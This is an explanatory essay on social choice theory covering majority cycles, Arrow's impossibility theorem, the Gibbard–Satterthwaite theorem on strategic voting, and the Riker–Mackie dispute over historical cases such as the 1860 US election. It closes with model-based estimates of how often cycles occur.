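# Do Arrow's Theorem, Majority Cycles and Strategic Voting Undermine Democratic Elections?

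## Arrow's theorem, majority cycles and the theorem on strategic voting

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective decision. Elections are its standard example, and two of its theorems are often seen as bad news for them. In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a single collective ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions, each of which looks modest on its own. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, working separately, proved that under practically every voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by casting an insincere ballot. In 1982 the political scientist William Riker argued from results of this kind that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea,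 and the dispute he started has not ended. Much of it is about what exactly the theorems establish, which is easiest to understand by starting with a much older puzzle about majorities.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose three voters rank three candidates, A, B and C, from best to worst:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C |
| 2 | B > C > A |
| 3 | C > A > B |

A list like this, with every voter's ranking in one election, is a preference profile. When the candidates are compared two at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, because voters 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C by the same margin, because voters 1 and 2 prefer B. But C also beats A, because voters 2 and 3 prefer C. The majority preferences are therefore inconsistent, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French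 mathematician who published the discovery in 1785.

Whoever takes office here, two out of three voters would have preferred one particular other candidate. If the group votes in stages, the order of the votes determines the winner. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins. The candidate who enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

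*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that contains Arrow's theorem, opens with the same profile, with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three options. Arrow added in a footnote that recent proposals in Congress for federal aid to schools (no aid, aid to public schools only, aid to public and parochial schools) showed the pattern in a pure form.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way majority vote, and a Condorcet loser is one who would lose every such vote. The three-voter cycle has neither.

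### Five ways of counting

A natural response is to stop comparing candidates in pairs and count the votes in some other way. Five rules, or families of rules, matter most:

- Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins.
- Under the two-round system, which France uses for its presidency, the two candidates with the most first-round votes meet in a second round, unless one of them already has more than half.
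- Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest first places drops out and those ballots pass to the next choice, until one candidate remains.
- Under the Borda count, a candidate earns points for each place on each ballot, and the highest total wins. With four candidates the usual scale is 3, 2, 1 and 0. The rule takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary and rival.
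- A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. These methods differ in what happens when there is none. One of them, Black's procedure, falls back on the Borda count.

These rules can disagree badly about the same ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* begins with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C > D |
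| 5 | A > C > B > D |
| 7 | B > D > C > A |
| 6 | C > B > D > A |

Plurality elects A, who has 8 first places against 7 for B and 6 for C. But 13 of the 21 voters put A last, which makes A the Condorcet loser. Under the two-round system, A and B advance to the runoff, which B wins 13 to 8. IRV also elects B, after eliminating D and then C. (With three candidates and no ties, these two rules always agree if voters keep to their rankings; with four or more, they can elect different candidates.) B also wins the Borda count, with 44 points to C's 38. But C is the Condorcet winner, beating A 13 to 8, D 14 to 7 and B 11 to 10.

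So the choice of rule can matter even without a cycle, and it isn't obvious which rule picks the right winner here. C wins every pairwise contest but beats B by only one vote, and all 21 voters prefer B to D. Condorcet thought the number of contests won should decide, Borda thought the margins should count too, and theorists still defend both views.

### Arrow's conditions

Condorcet, Borda and their successors mostly examined the properties of particular voting rules. Arrow instead started with a list of properties and asked which procedures have them.

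Arrow's procedures take in a preference profile and return a collective ranking of all the candidates, possibly with ties. The ballots don't record how strongly voters feel, because Arrow saw no meaningful way to compare the intensity of one person's preferences with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the form of his conditions that has since become standard.

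*Unrestricted domain.* The procedure must give a result for every possible profile. If voters may rank candidates as equal, there are 13 ways to rank three candidates, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Arrow required an unrestricted domain because a society adopts a rule before it knows what its members will want.

The social ranking must be *transitive*, meaning that if society ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. The three-voter cycle shows that pairwise majority voting cannot satisfy both this condition and the first. Arrow initially defended transitivity as part of rational choice. After critics objected that a society is not a person, he argued instead that transitivity makes the outcome independent of the path by which the group reaches it, which avoids the agenda problem described above.

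*Unanimity.* If every voter prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.

*No dictator.* There is no voter whose strict preferences society follows on every pair of candidates, whatever everyone else thinks.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that society's ranking of A and B depend only on how voters rank A against B. If each voter ranks A against B the same way in two profiles, the collective order of A and B must be the same in both, even if voters rank C differently.

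IIA is the hardest of the five conditions to understand, so consider a case that violates it. Three voters use a Borda count with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Voter 1 ranks A > B > C > D, and the other two rank B > A > C > D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If voter 1 then moves B from second place to last, making the ballot A > C > D > B, B falls to 9 points and A wins with 10. Every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but their collective order has reversed because voter 1 moved C and D above B.

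Arrow motivated IIA with the example of a candidate who dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. He argued that officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and use what remains of the rankings, since otherwise the result would depend on whether the death came before or after polling day. Critics have pointed out that this example removes a candidate while leaving opinions unchanged, whereas IIA compares two sets of opinions about the same candidates. The two ideas are closely related, but the proof requires the second. Whether an election ought to satisfy IIA or the other conditions is a separate philosophical question, and Arrow himself called all of them value judgments.

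His theorem is that with at least three candidates and at least two voters, no procedure satisfies all five conditions. With only two candidates, simple majority rule satisfies all five. The 1950 paper used a slightly different list of conditions. There, Arrow derived unanimity instead of assuming it, using IIA and the requirements that rising in a voter's ranking never hurts a candidate and that no collective preference is fixed in advance.

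### Why the theorem holds

The usual proof, as Cato describes it, uses two lemmas about groups of voters. A group is decisive for A over B if society ranks A above B whenever all the group's members do, whatever other voters think. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive for every pair. The proof then shrinks this decisive group until only one person is left.

The first lemma is that a group with power over one pair of candidates has power over all pairs. Suppose society ranks A above B at least when everyone in a group G does and everyone outside G disagrees. Let C be any third candidate. Suppose the members of G rank A > B > C, and everyone else ranks B above both A and C, with A and C in any order. Society ranks A above B because of G's power over that pair, and B above C because every voter does. By transitivity, it ranks A above C. But the outsiders could order A and C either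 way, and by IIA society's ranking of A and C depends only on how voters rank those two. So society ranks A above C whenever everyone in G does, however the others vote, which makes G decisive for A over C. A mirror-image argument, in which G ranks C > A > B and everyone else ranks both B and C above A, makes G decisive for C over B. Repeating these two steps covers every pair.

The second lemma is that a decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Cut G into two parts, G1 and G2, and arrange the voters like this:

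| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | A > B > C |
| G2 | B > C > A |
| Everyone else | C > A > B |

This is Condorcet's cycle with groups in place of the three voters. Everyone in G prefers B to C, so society ranks B above C. If society also ranks A above C, G1 has prevailed against everybody else, because only G1 prefers A to C. If society does not rank A above C, then C is at least level with A, and B is above C, so B is above A. Only G2 prefers B to A, so in this case G2 has prevailed against everybody else. By IIA, the group that prevailed also prevails in every profile where the voters divide the same way on that pair, and the first lemma extends this to all other pairs. Either G1 or G2 is therefore decisive.

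We can divide that part in two and keep dividing. The electorate is finite, so the process ends with a single voter who is decisive for every pair of alternatives and is therefore a dictator.

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) reviews recent proofs that establish the exact connection between cycles and Arrow's theorem. Any procedure that satisfies unanimity, IIA and the ban on dictators produces a cycle for at least one profile. Pairwise majority voting is the most familiar such procedure. Plurality, the two-round system, IRV and the Borda count avoid cycles because they violate IIA, as does any Condorcet method that still returns a transitive ranking when the majorities form a cycle.

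### Strategic voting

Arrow took the rankings as given and did not ask whether voters would report them truthfully. Strategic voting means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences to get a better result. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a conjecture that no non-trivial voting system can prevent it, provided the system doesn't use chance. Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that accept any rankings and always name exactly one winner. If at least three candidates can win under such a rule, then either one voter dictates the result or, in at least one profile, some voter does better by voting insincerely.

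Take 100 voters under plurality:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A > B > C |
| 35 | B > A > C |
| 25 | C > B > A |

If everyone votes sincerely, A wins with 40 votes to B's 35 and C's 25. If C's 25 supporters, who prefer B to A, vote for B instead, B wins by 60 to 40. An election is coalitionally manipulable when some group of voters could all have gained by voting insincerely while everyone else voted sincerely.

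The theorem is about a single voter, and here one C supporter who switched to B would not change the result, since A would still lead 40 to 36. But if C's supporters switched one at a time, A and B would be level on 40 after five switches, so either the fifth or the sixth switch would change the winner from A to B, depending on how the rule breaks ties. In a slightly different electorate, where everyone who switched earlier sincerely ranks B first, the voter who makes that decisive switch gains by acting alone and voting insincerely.

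This example contains no cycle. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25, but sincere plurality voting fails to elect B. C is a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes which of the others wins. The example also shows plurality voting violating IIA. When 25 voters switch from C > B > A to B > C > A, the collective order of A and B changes even though no voter's ranking of A against B does. Proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem generalize this link between strategic voting and IIA. The Borda example showed it too, since a voter 1 who truly ranked B second would have had an incentive to rank B last. Borda is said to have replied to complaints about such voting that his scheme was meant for honest people.

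In the plurality example, though, the insincere votes elect the candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others, so "manipulable" does not mean "corrupt".

Runoffs do not remove the problem, and they can produce a stranger version of it, in which voters elect their favourite by ranking another candidate first. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on voting methods, 8 voters rank A > B > C, 5 rank C > A > B and 4 rank B > C > A. Under IRV, B drops out first, those four ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8. If two of A's supporters put B first instead, A and B have 6 first places each and C has 5. C then drops out, those five ballots go to A, and A wins 11 to 6.

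Arrow's theorem can be avoided if voters grade the candidates, say from excellent to terrible, instead of ranking them. Ordering candidates by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left this possibility out. However, a closely related impossibility returns if voters may differ widely in what they mean by "good". Gibbard's theorem still applies to grading because he proved it for game forms, which are more general than voting systems. A game form consists of the actions open to each player and the outcome that each combination of actions produces, with no assumption about the players' preferences. Gibbard showed that only trivial game forms can guarantee every player a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do, for all the preferences the players might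 have. Grading candidates counts as an action in this sense, and it can be done strategically. For example, a voter who honestly gives C a 3 and A a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 may be able to get C elected by giving them 4 and 1 instead.

Still, the theorem's scope is fairly limited. Voters have no reason to misreport their preferences under majority rule between two candidates. They also have no reason to do so under a lottery that draws one ballot at random and elects its top-ranked candidate, though few people would want to choose a president this way.

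### Some profile, for every rule

Both theorems show that for every rule that meets certain conditions, there is *some* profile that causes trouble. In Arrow's theorem, the rule breaches one of his requirements, and in Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, a voter can gain by voting insincerely. Neither theorem gives the probability of such a profile. If no voter ranks two candidates equally, three voters can rank three candidates in 216 ways between them (6 × 6 × 6), and a rule that failed in one of the 216 would illustrate Arrow's theorem as well as a rule that failed in 200.

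Arrow wrote in 1950 that the paradox of majority voting "need not occur"; only some preference patterns would produce it. But he concluded that majority voting is unsatisfactory unless one can exclude those patterns in advance. That standard is reasonable for someone writing a constitution for voters not yet born, but much less obviously so for judging an election that has already taken place. The voters in that election had one particular preference profile, and the question is whether that profile produces the paradox.

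Majority cycles cannot occur in some kinds of profile. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite point. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority voting always gives a transitive ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The three-voter cycle cannot fit on any line, because the middle candidate of three would be nobody's last choice, while in the cycle each candidate is somebody's last choice. Only evidence about voters can show how closely real electorates fit this pattern.

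The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that in some profile a voter can gain by casting an insincere ballot. To do so, the voter would have to notice the opportunity, know enough about how others will vote, and be willing to act on it. The theorem does not show how often voters meet these conditions.

Researchers can use either mathematical models or data from ballots and surveys to estimate how often majority cycles and opportunities for strategic voting arise in real elections. The two methods may give different answers.

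Cycles and opportunities for strategic voting do not always change the result of an election. A cycle among the candidates in fifth, sixth and seventh place does not affect who wins. Voters might not use an opportunity to manipulate an election, and insincere votes on two sides can cancel out. But the preferences of the 21 voters above contained no cycle, and which of three candidates won still depended on the voting rule.

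Neither answer by itself establishes legitimacy. If an equally defensible rule would have elected somebody else, voters may still accept the actual winner because they accepted the rule beforehand. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to find out whether they do. But counting cycles cannot settle whether voters *should* accept the winner, or whether the winner's right to govern ever depended on expressing a single popular will.

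## Riker's case against the popular will and its historical examples

William Riker (1920–1993), a political scientist at the University of Rochester, did as much as anyone to bring game theory into the study of politics. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he supported his argument against the popular will with examples from American history in which he believed he had found majority cycles and manipulated votes. The dispute over his book is therefore partly about logic and partly about what happened in Congress in 1846 and in the 1860 election.

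The fullest reply to Riker is Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003). Mackie came to political science in midlife, after helping to found and lead a forestry workers' cooperative, and was startled when his teachers described democratic voting as meaningless.

### The argument

Riker gave the words "liberalism" and "populism" in his title his own meanings. Mackie explains in his opening chapter, *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, that Riker calls a theory of democracy populist if it requires a systematic connection between the will of the citizens and public policy. The term does not refer to demagogues, and Mackie thinks it describes what almost everyone means by democracy. Liberalism, in Riker's sense, requires only that voters be able to remove officials they disapprove of.

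In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Keith Dowding (2006) found three versions of populism in Riker's book. In one, voting is a way of discovering an objectively correct common interest, much as a jury tries to discover the truth. Riker mentioned this idea but hardly argued against it. In a strong version based on preferences, an election yields *the* correct summary of what voters want. In a weaker one, a community may simply adopt some reasonable rule and treat its result as the popular will. Riker used Arrow's theorem against the strong version and the possibility of manipulation against the weak one.

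His case can be set out in six steps:

1. Reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same rankings, and none of them is uniquely correct. How often they disagree in practice is an empirical question, and whether one rule is best is partly a philosophical one.
2. Majorities can cycle, and the cycle can stay hidden because most procedures never compare every pair of options. The possibility is mathematical, but the frequency is empirical.
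3. People who control the agenda, raise new issues or vote insincerely can change the result. That they sometimes *could* is a theorem. How often they succeed is empirical.
4. Observers see votes and not preferences, so they cannot tell which results somebody has manipulated. This too is an empirical claim, about what evidence is available.
5. An election result is therefore arbitrary or meaningless as an expression of the popular will. This is an inference from the first four steps.
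6. The only defensible purpose of voting is therefore to let citizens remove officials, who will behave better because they fear removal. This is a conclusion about values, with an empirical assumption about officials inside it.

As Dowding points out, "arbitrary" here means that the result depends on the voting method as well as on the voters' preferences, not that it is random. Riker illustrated this by saying that even Zeus, knowing every voter's true tastes, could not predict the result without also knowing the voting method (quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014, *Empirical social choice*).

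Riker used the term heresthetics for the art of winning by changing the agenda or the issues. *Public Choice Defended*, by the legal scholar Saul Levmore (2005), gives a hypothetical example. Suppose a legislature is choosing a country to receive $1 billion in aid, and majorities prefer Egypt to both Greece and Turkey. An opponent could propose giving Egypt the money on condition that Egypt spend it in the United States, or giving Egypt $1.2 billion, and keep making such proposals until one divides Egypt's supporters and creates a cycle. Mackie regards a cycle among such similar options as harmless. Levmore answers that $200 million is significant to someone whose own priority goes unfunded because of it.

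Kurrild-Klitgaard summarizes Riker's position as the claim that cycles are almost universal but usually go unseen. Riker needed a claim this strong because if one election in a thousand had a cycle and one in a thousand was manipulated, everything in the first three steps would still be possible, but it would be odd to call the other results meaningless.

Riker meant to close this gap by claiming that preferences are unknowable. He wrote that the social choice is sometimes an artifact of the method, and that "usually we never know for sure just when". Mackie objects that this doesn't justify distrusting every result. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) he writes that undetected manipulation may be possible in any one vote without being possible in all votes taken together. Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes reasons this way, and compares it to concluding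 that he can never know what his wife has just said because he missed it once. But Dowding denies that Riker's main claim depends on this mistake.

Another of Mackie's objections is harder to answer. To manipulate an agenda, a politician must know roughly what the other voters want, so anyone who offers cases of manipulation is assuming that preferences can be known. A historian who claims to have found a cycle is assuming this too. Riker could reply, correctly, that insiders often know more than the public does, but then he needs evidence of what the insiders knew.

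### The election of 1860

Riker's most ambitious example was the election that made Abraham Lincoln president. Lincoln's Republicans opposed the spread of slavery. The Democrats had split. Stephen Douglas wanted the people of each territory to decide the question by a local vote, while John Breckinridge ran as the candidate of the pro-slavery Democrats. John Bell led the Constitutional Union party, made up mostly of elderly former Whigs, whose platform avoided the subject. Indiana University Libraries give the result as follows (the percentages are calculated from their totals):

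| Candidate | Popular votes | Share | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 1,865,908 | 39.8% | 180 |
| Douglas | 1,380,202 | 29.5% | 12 |
| Breckinridge | 848,019 | 18.1% | 72 |
| Bell | 590,901 | 12.6% | 39 |

Voters had named only one candidate each. Riker took these first choices and estimated how each candidate's supporters would have ranked the other three. The economists Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, reproduce his estimates and compare them with a set of their own. They wrote to 100 historians of the period and asked what percentage of each candidate's voters held each plausible ranking. Twenty-one replied, 13 of them with complete answers, and Tabarrok and Spector took the average. With Breckinridge left out of the rankings, the two estimates look like this:

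| Ranking | Riker | Average of 13 historians |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln > Douglas > Bell | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Lincoln > Bell > Douglas | 30.2% | 18.6% |
| Douglas > Lincoln > Bell | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Douglas > Bell > Lincoln | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Bell > Lincoln > Douglas | 6.4% | 1.7% |
| Bell > Douglas > Lincoln | 15.0% | 22.0% |

Riker's figures illustrate his thesis very well because they contain a cycle and the winner depends on the voting rule. Douglas beats Lincoln by 53.7% to 46.2%, Lincoln beats Bell by 54.3% to 45.7%, and Bell beats Douglas by 51.7% to 48.3%. Breckinridge loses to all three. (These percentages come from adding up the full rankings that Tabarrok and Spector print, with an evident misprint corrected. Tabarrok and Spector describe all three margins in the cycle as below one point, but the rankings do not support this.) Lincoln wins under plurality, Douglas wins under the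 Borda count, and Bell wins if each voter names two candidates.

The cycle depends mainly on Riker's guess that about 76% of Lincoln's voters preferred Bell to Douglas. If the figure were 71% and everything else stayed the same, Douglas would beat both Bell and Lincoln, and there would be no cycle. Mackie disputed this guess. The main reason to doubt it, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *1860 and electoral systems* (2008), a blog summary of his analysis, is that Bell received only about 2% of the vote in the states Lincoln carried.

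That figure suggests that few northern voters took much interest in Bell. It isn't decisive, because a compromise candidate can be many people's second choice and hardly anyone's first, and both Lincoln and Bell had been Whigs. But Riker needed about three-quarters of Lincoln's supporters to prefer Bell to Douglas, a well-known politician from Illinois. The historians' average estimate is 47%. On their figures, Douglas is the Condorcet winner, beating both Lincoln and Bell by about 58 to 42.

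The historians were guessing too, since nobody had polled Lincoln's voters about Bell. An average of 13 opinions can also hide a good deal of disagreement, and Tabarrok and Spector say they found no meaningful way to measure the spread. Still, the historians had written about the election or the politics of the period and had no theory of cycles to defend. Their answers make Riker's cycle look like the product of an extreme assumption.

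Douglas, however, beats Lincoln in both reconstructions. If either is roughly right, Lincoln became president although a majority of voters nationwide preferred Douglas to him. This supports Riker's claim that the voting rule can decide the winner, even though the cycle he describes probably didn't exist. But on the historians' figures the voters did have a collective preference for Douglas, who would have won under the Borda count, the two-round system or any Condorcet method. A populist can reasonably conclude that the voters' wishes were coherent and that the United States had a bad rule for choosing presidents.

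The election rule also differed from simple plurality. A candidate needed a majority in the electoral college, and nearly every state gave all its electors to the candidate with the most votes there. Tabarrok and Spector note that Lincoln would still have had a majority of electors if every vote against him had gone to a single opponent. Parties printed their own ballot papers, no candidate had electors standing in every state, and Lincoln's party did not even campaign in ten southern states. If ballots had listed every candidate, the candidates would have campaigned differently, and voters' rankings might have changed. Comparing voting rules while holding the rankings fixed cannot account for this.

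Riker also thought that politicians had manufactured the situation. In his account, as Mackie summarizes it, the Democratic leadership had kept slavery off the agenda since the Missouri Compromise of 1820, and northern Whigs revived it to split the Democrats, first with the Wilmot Proviso of 1846 and finally in Lincoln's election. The Democrats did split. At their convention in Charleston, Douglas's supporters won the platform fight over slavery by 165 to 138, with delegates dividing almost entirely by region, and most of the pro-slavery delegates later walked out and nominated Breckinridge. But politicians can profit from a conflict they did not create, and the regional vote suggests that tactics alone did not cause this one.

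The 1860 case is unusually important to Riker's book for a single example. Mackie's chapter *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* points out that Riker relied on it again when he summed up his argument against populism.

### The Wilmot Proviso and the Constitutional Convention

In 1846, during the war with Mexico, President James Polk asked Congress for an emergency appropriation that would in effect begin the purchase of the northern half of that country. Northern Democrats in the House moved an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery in any land acquired. Riker treated this as a choice among three options: the appropriation alone, the appropriation with the ban, and no appropriation. He argued that none of them had a stable majority.

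The House votes alone do not show a cycle. Members adopted the amendment and then passed the amended bill, but the Senate's session ended before it voted. If House members voted sincerely, the appropriation with the ban beat both alternatives, making it the Condorcet winner in that chamber. Anyone who claims there was a cycle must argue that some members voted against their real preferences, and must infer those preferences from speeches, party and region. The House never chose directly between the plain appropriation and nothing, so the result of that comparison must also be inferred.

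Mackie devotes a chapter to the Wilmot Proviso and rejects Riker's reading of it. In his larger story, Riker presents the proviso as a northern Whig device for dividing the Democrats, which fits poorly with the fact that Democrats proposed it.

Riker believed that the delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 also faced a cycle when deciding how to choose the president. The three options he identified were a joint ballot of the two chambers of the legislature, separate ballots in each chamber, and electors in the states. He thought the supporters of electors prevailed because they cared more about winning. Mackie replied that Riker had treated similar but distinct proposals as the same. He argued that the reversal, the tie and the cycle Riker saw all disappear once the proposals are separated.

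This kind of error could easily arise. Suppose delegates reject a plan for electors chosen in one way and later accept a plan for electors chosen in another. A historian who labels both plans "electors" will record that the convention changed its mind for no reason, although every delegate may have been consistent. According to Mackie, the convention eventually sent the question to a committee in which supporters of electors had an overwhelming majority. That majority explains the committee's recommendation without a cycle, but it doesn't explain why the convention chose those members.

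Mackie went through the rest of Riker's published cases and those of other scholars. In eight of his book's 18 chapters, he argues that manipulation is rare in real politics. Dowding, who disagrees with much of the book, calls these chapters its best part. He reports that for each case Mackie argues either that the manipulation did not happen or that the evidence for it is extremely weak. Mackie accepts that politicians try to manipulate agendas, but he thinks other politicians are usually too shrewd to let them succeed.

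### The defence of Riker

Critics have been less impressed by the rest of the book. Hinich (2005), reviewing *Democracy Defended*, found its treatment of social choice theory "excessively argumentative". Dowding thinks Mackie refutes Riker's claim that manipulation is everywhere but fails to show that any voting rule delivers the true will of the voters.

His argument builds on one of Mackie's examples. Five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians must agree on one drink for a reception. Out of six drinks, the business school group ranks beer first and coffee second, while the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Beer wins a majority vote by 5 to 4. Mackie prefers the Borda count, which takes account of how low the theologians rank beer. Under that rule, coffee wins by 40 points to 25. Mackie uses the example to argue that we need not worry when a rule violates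 IIA.

Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians rank them at the bottom, also below beer. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 points to 56, although the theologians still cannot drink it. An organizer who wanted alcohol at the reception could produce this result by adding these drinks to the menu. The theologians could respond by insincerely ranking beer last, which cuts its score to 45 and makes coffee the winner again.

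The Borda count counts how many options lie between two others, and that number depends on who wrote the list, so it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Dowding concludes that if the theologians deserve protection, it is because their objection to alcohol has special weight, and a constitution should protect it as a right. This argument is a persuasive reply to the claim that one rule captures the popular will. It gives much less support to the idea that real elections are arbitrary, which would require people to pad the list of candidates often and successfully, with nobody responding.

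Dowding also defends Riker by widening the meaning of strategic voting. The person a voter would most like in office is rarely on the ballot, so nearly everyone votes for somebody less preferred who has a chance of winning. In that sense almost all voting is tactical, and no election shows what people would choose from every possible option. Dowding wonders whether this is a Pyrrhic victory for Riker, because shoppers also choose only from what is on sale and what they can afford. The claim is true but far weaker than Riker's, since a voter who picks the best of five candidates still gives real information about those five.

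Dowding points out that Mackie set aside one of Riker's examples because he found it distasteful, though it is awkward for Mackie's argument. In 1978 the researchers Charles Plott and Michael Levine described how they had manipulated a flying club's decision about which aircraft to buy by designing its agenda. Dowding regards this as a clear example of successful manipulation, and one that shows how much depends on the manipulators knowing more than everyone else. A small club whose members trust whoever draws up the agenda is easier to manipulate than a legislature full of rival professionals, but the case disproves the claim that agenda manipulation never works.

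Levmore instead argues that even if Mackie has refuted every alleged cycle in the history of Congress, this would not refute the theory. A theory that obesity causes heart attacks may still be right even if several patients a doctor cites as evidence turn out not to have had heart attacks. Levmore adds that Congress is a terrible place to look for cycles, because party discipline limits the options, members vote on two alternatives at a time, and a defeated proposal normally needs more than a simple majority to return. He expects more cycles in families, classrooms and party primaries with many candidates.

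This point is good, but it combines two effects that have different consequences for Riker's argument. Voting on two options at a time hides a cycle without removing it, so the order of the votes may still decide the result, as he feared. Party discipline and a short list of options can prevent a cycle from forming among the proposals before Congress. The result then does not depend on the order of the votes, although it may depend on who kept other proposals out. A historian who finds no cycles in the voting record cannot always tell which of these happened.

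Levmore's evidence for cycles elsewhere is mostly intuition. He doubts, for instance, that Jimmy Carter in 1976, Ronald Reagan in 1980, George H. W. Bush in 1988 or Bill Clinton in 1992 could have beaten every rival for their party's nomination head-to-head. Even if he is right, another candidate in each race might have beaten every rival, in which case there was no cycle.

### What reconstructed cases can show

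A vote for one of four candidates doesn't show which of six possible orders the voter would put the other three in. Whether there was a cycle in the 1860 presidential election depends on those missing rankings, which Riker had to fill in for more than four million voters. Saunders (2005), summarizing the dispute, notes that Riker's cycle results from an assumption about Lincoln's voters. The 1846 House votes contain more information because members voted more than once, but a historian must still decide which votes were sincere.

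Some cases rest on better data. Riker retold the case of scientists who ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that two voting procedures applied to their rankings chose one set of trajectories and two others chose a different set, while plurality would have chosen a third. Because nobody had to guess the rankings, this is solid evidence that reasonable rules can produce different results in practice. But it involved a small group of experts making a technical choice, so it provides little evidence about national electorates.

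Kurrild-Klitgaard also describes Warren Smith's analysis of a more recent case, Romania's 2009 presidential election. Traian Băsescu won the second round against Mircea Geoană by 50.33% to 49.66%. Campaign polls had asked voters about several head-to-head contests, and from these Smith concluded that Crin Antonescu would have beaten Băsescu but lost to Geoană, which completes a cycle. He put the probability that the election contained at least one cycle above 99%. Polls are much better evidence than guesses about the preferences of people long dead. But Smith's confidence seems high, because Băsescu's win over Geoană, which the cycle depends on, had an official margin of only two-thirds of a percentage point and there may have been fraud.

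Riker's cases are also not a random sample. He looked for moments when American politics had changed direction unexpectedly, and the 1860 election, with four substantial candidates and a country close to civil war, was one of the least typical he could have picked. Even if all his reconstructions were right, they would show only that cycles and manipulation have occurred at some extraordinary moments, and we could not infer from them what happens in an ordinary election.

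Dowding mentions the critics' complaint that Riker's school had surveyed nearly 3,000 years of politics and found only about a dozen examples of agenda manipulation. The complaint somewhat weakens the claim that manipulation is ubiquitous, but nobody checked all the other votes in that period for manipulation. Levmore raises the same difficulty about Congress, where even ten or twenty genuine cycles would be few among thousands of important votes. Mackie's refutations remove Riker's examples but don't show how many cycles went unnoticed. To estimate how common cycles are, researchers need to study elections that they selected without knowing whether any of them contained one.

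## How often mathematical models predict cycles

Theorists can estimate how common cycles are without election results by starting from an assumption about how voters form their rankings. The estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption. For three candidates and a large electorate, the best-known models give a probability of a cycle ranging from practically zero to about 9%.

### Voters who rank at random

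The most studied model is impartial culture, in which every voter independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three voters and three candidates, 12 of the 216 possible profiles contain a cycle, which is 5.6%. The figure rises as voters join and levels off at

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

According to Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published this limit in 1952 without explaining his method. The limit follows from the correlation between a candidate's pairwise results. Of the three rankings that put A above B, two also put A above C, so a candidate who wins one pairwise contest is more likely to win the other. A's margins over B and C have a correlation of 1/3. In a large electorate the two margins follow a joint normal distribution, and the probability that both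 are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 30.4%. Each of the three candidates has this chance of being the Condorcet winner, which adds up to 91.2% and leaves 8.8% for a cycle. If the three contests were independent coin tosses, two of the eight possible patterns would be cycles, and the probability of a cycle would be 25%.

More candidates make matters worse. The table shows the probability that no Condorcet winner exists, from figures that Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects:

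| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| Very many voters | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 41.5% |

With ten candidates and very many voters, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner is 48.9%, and it approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*, proved that for any odd number of voters from three upwards, each extra candidate makes a Condorcet winner strictly less likely. With three or more candidates, adding two voters to an odd electorate also makes a Condorcet winner strictly less likely. Cycles are more common than the absence of a Condorcet winner, because with four or more candidates there can also be a cycle among the candidates the Condorcet winner beats.

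Under impartial culture, a crowded race would have no Condorcet winner almost half the time, which, taken at face value, supports Riker. But the model assumes that the population is evenly split on every pair of candidates, so chance alone produces every majority. Harrison-Trainor notes that the margins are then usually of the order of the square root of the number of voters. With a million voters, that is about 1,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point, so a cycle is nearly a three-way tie.

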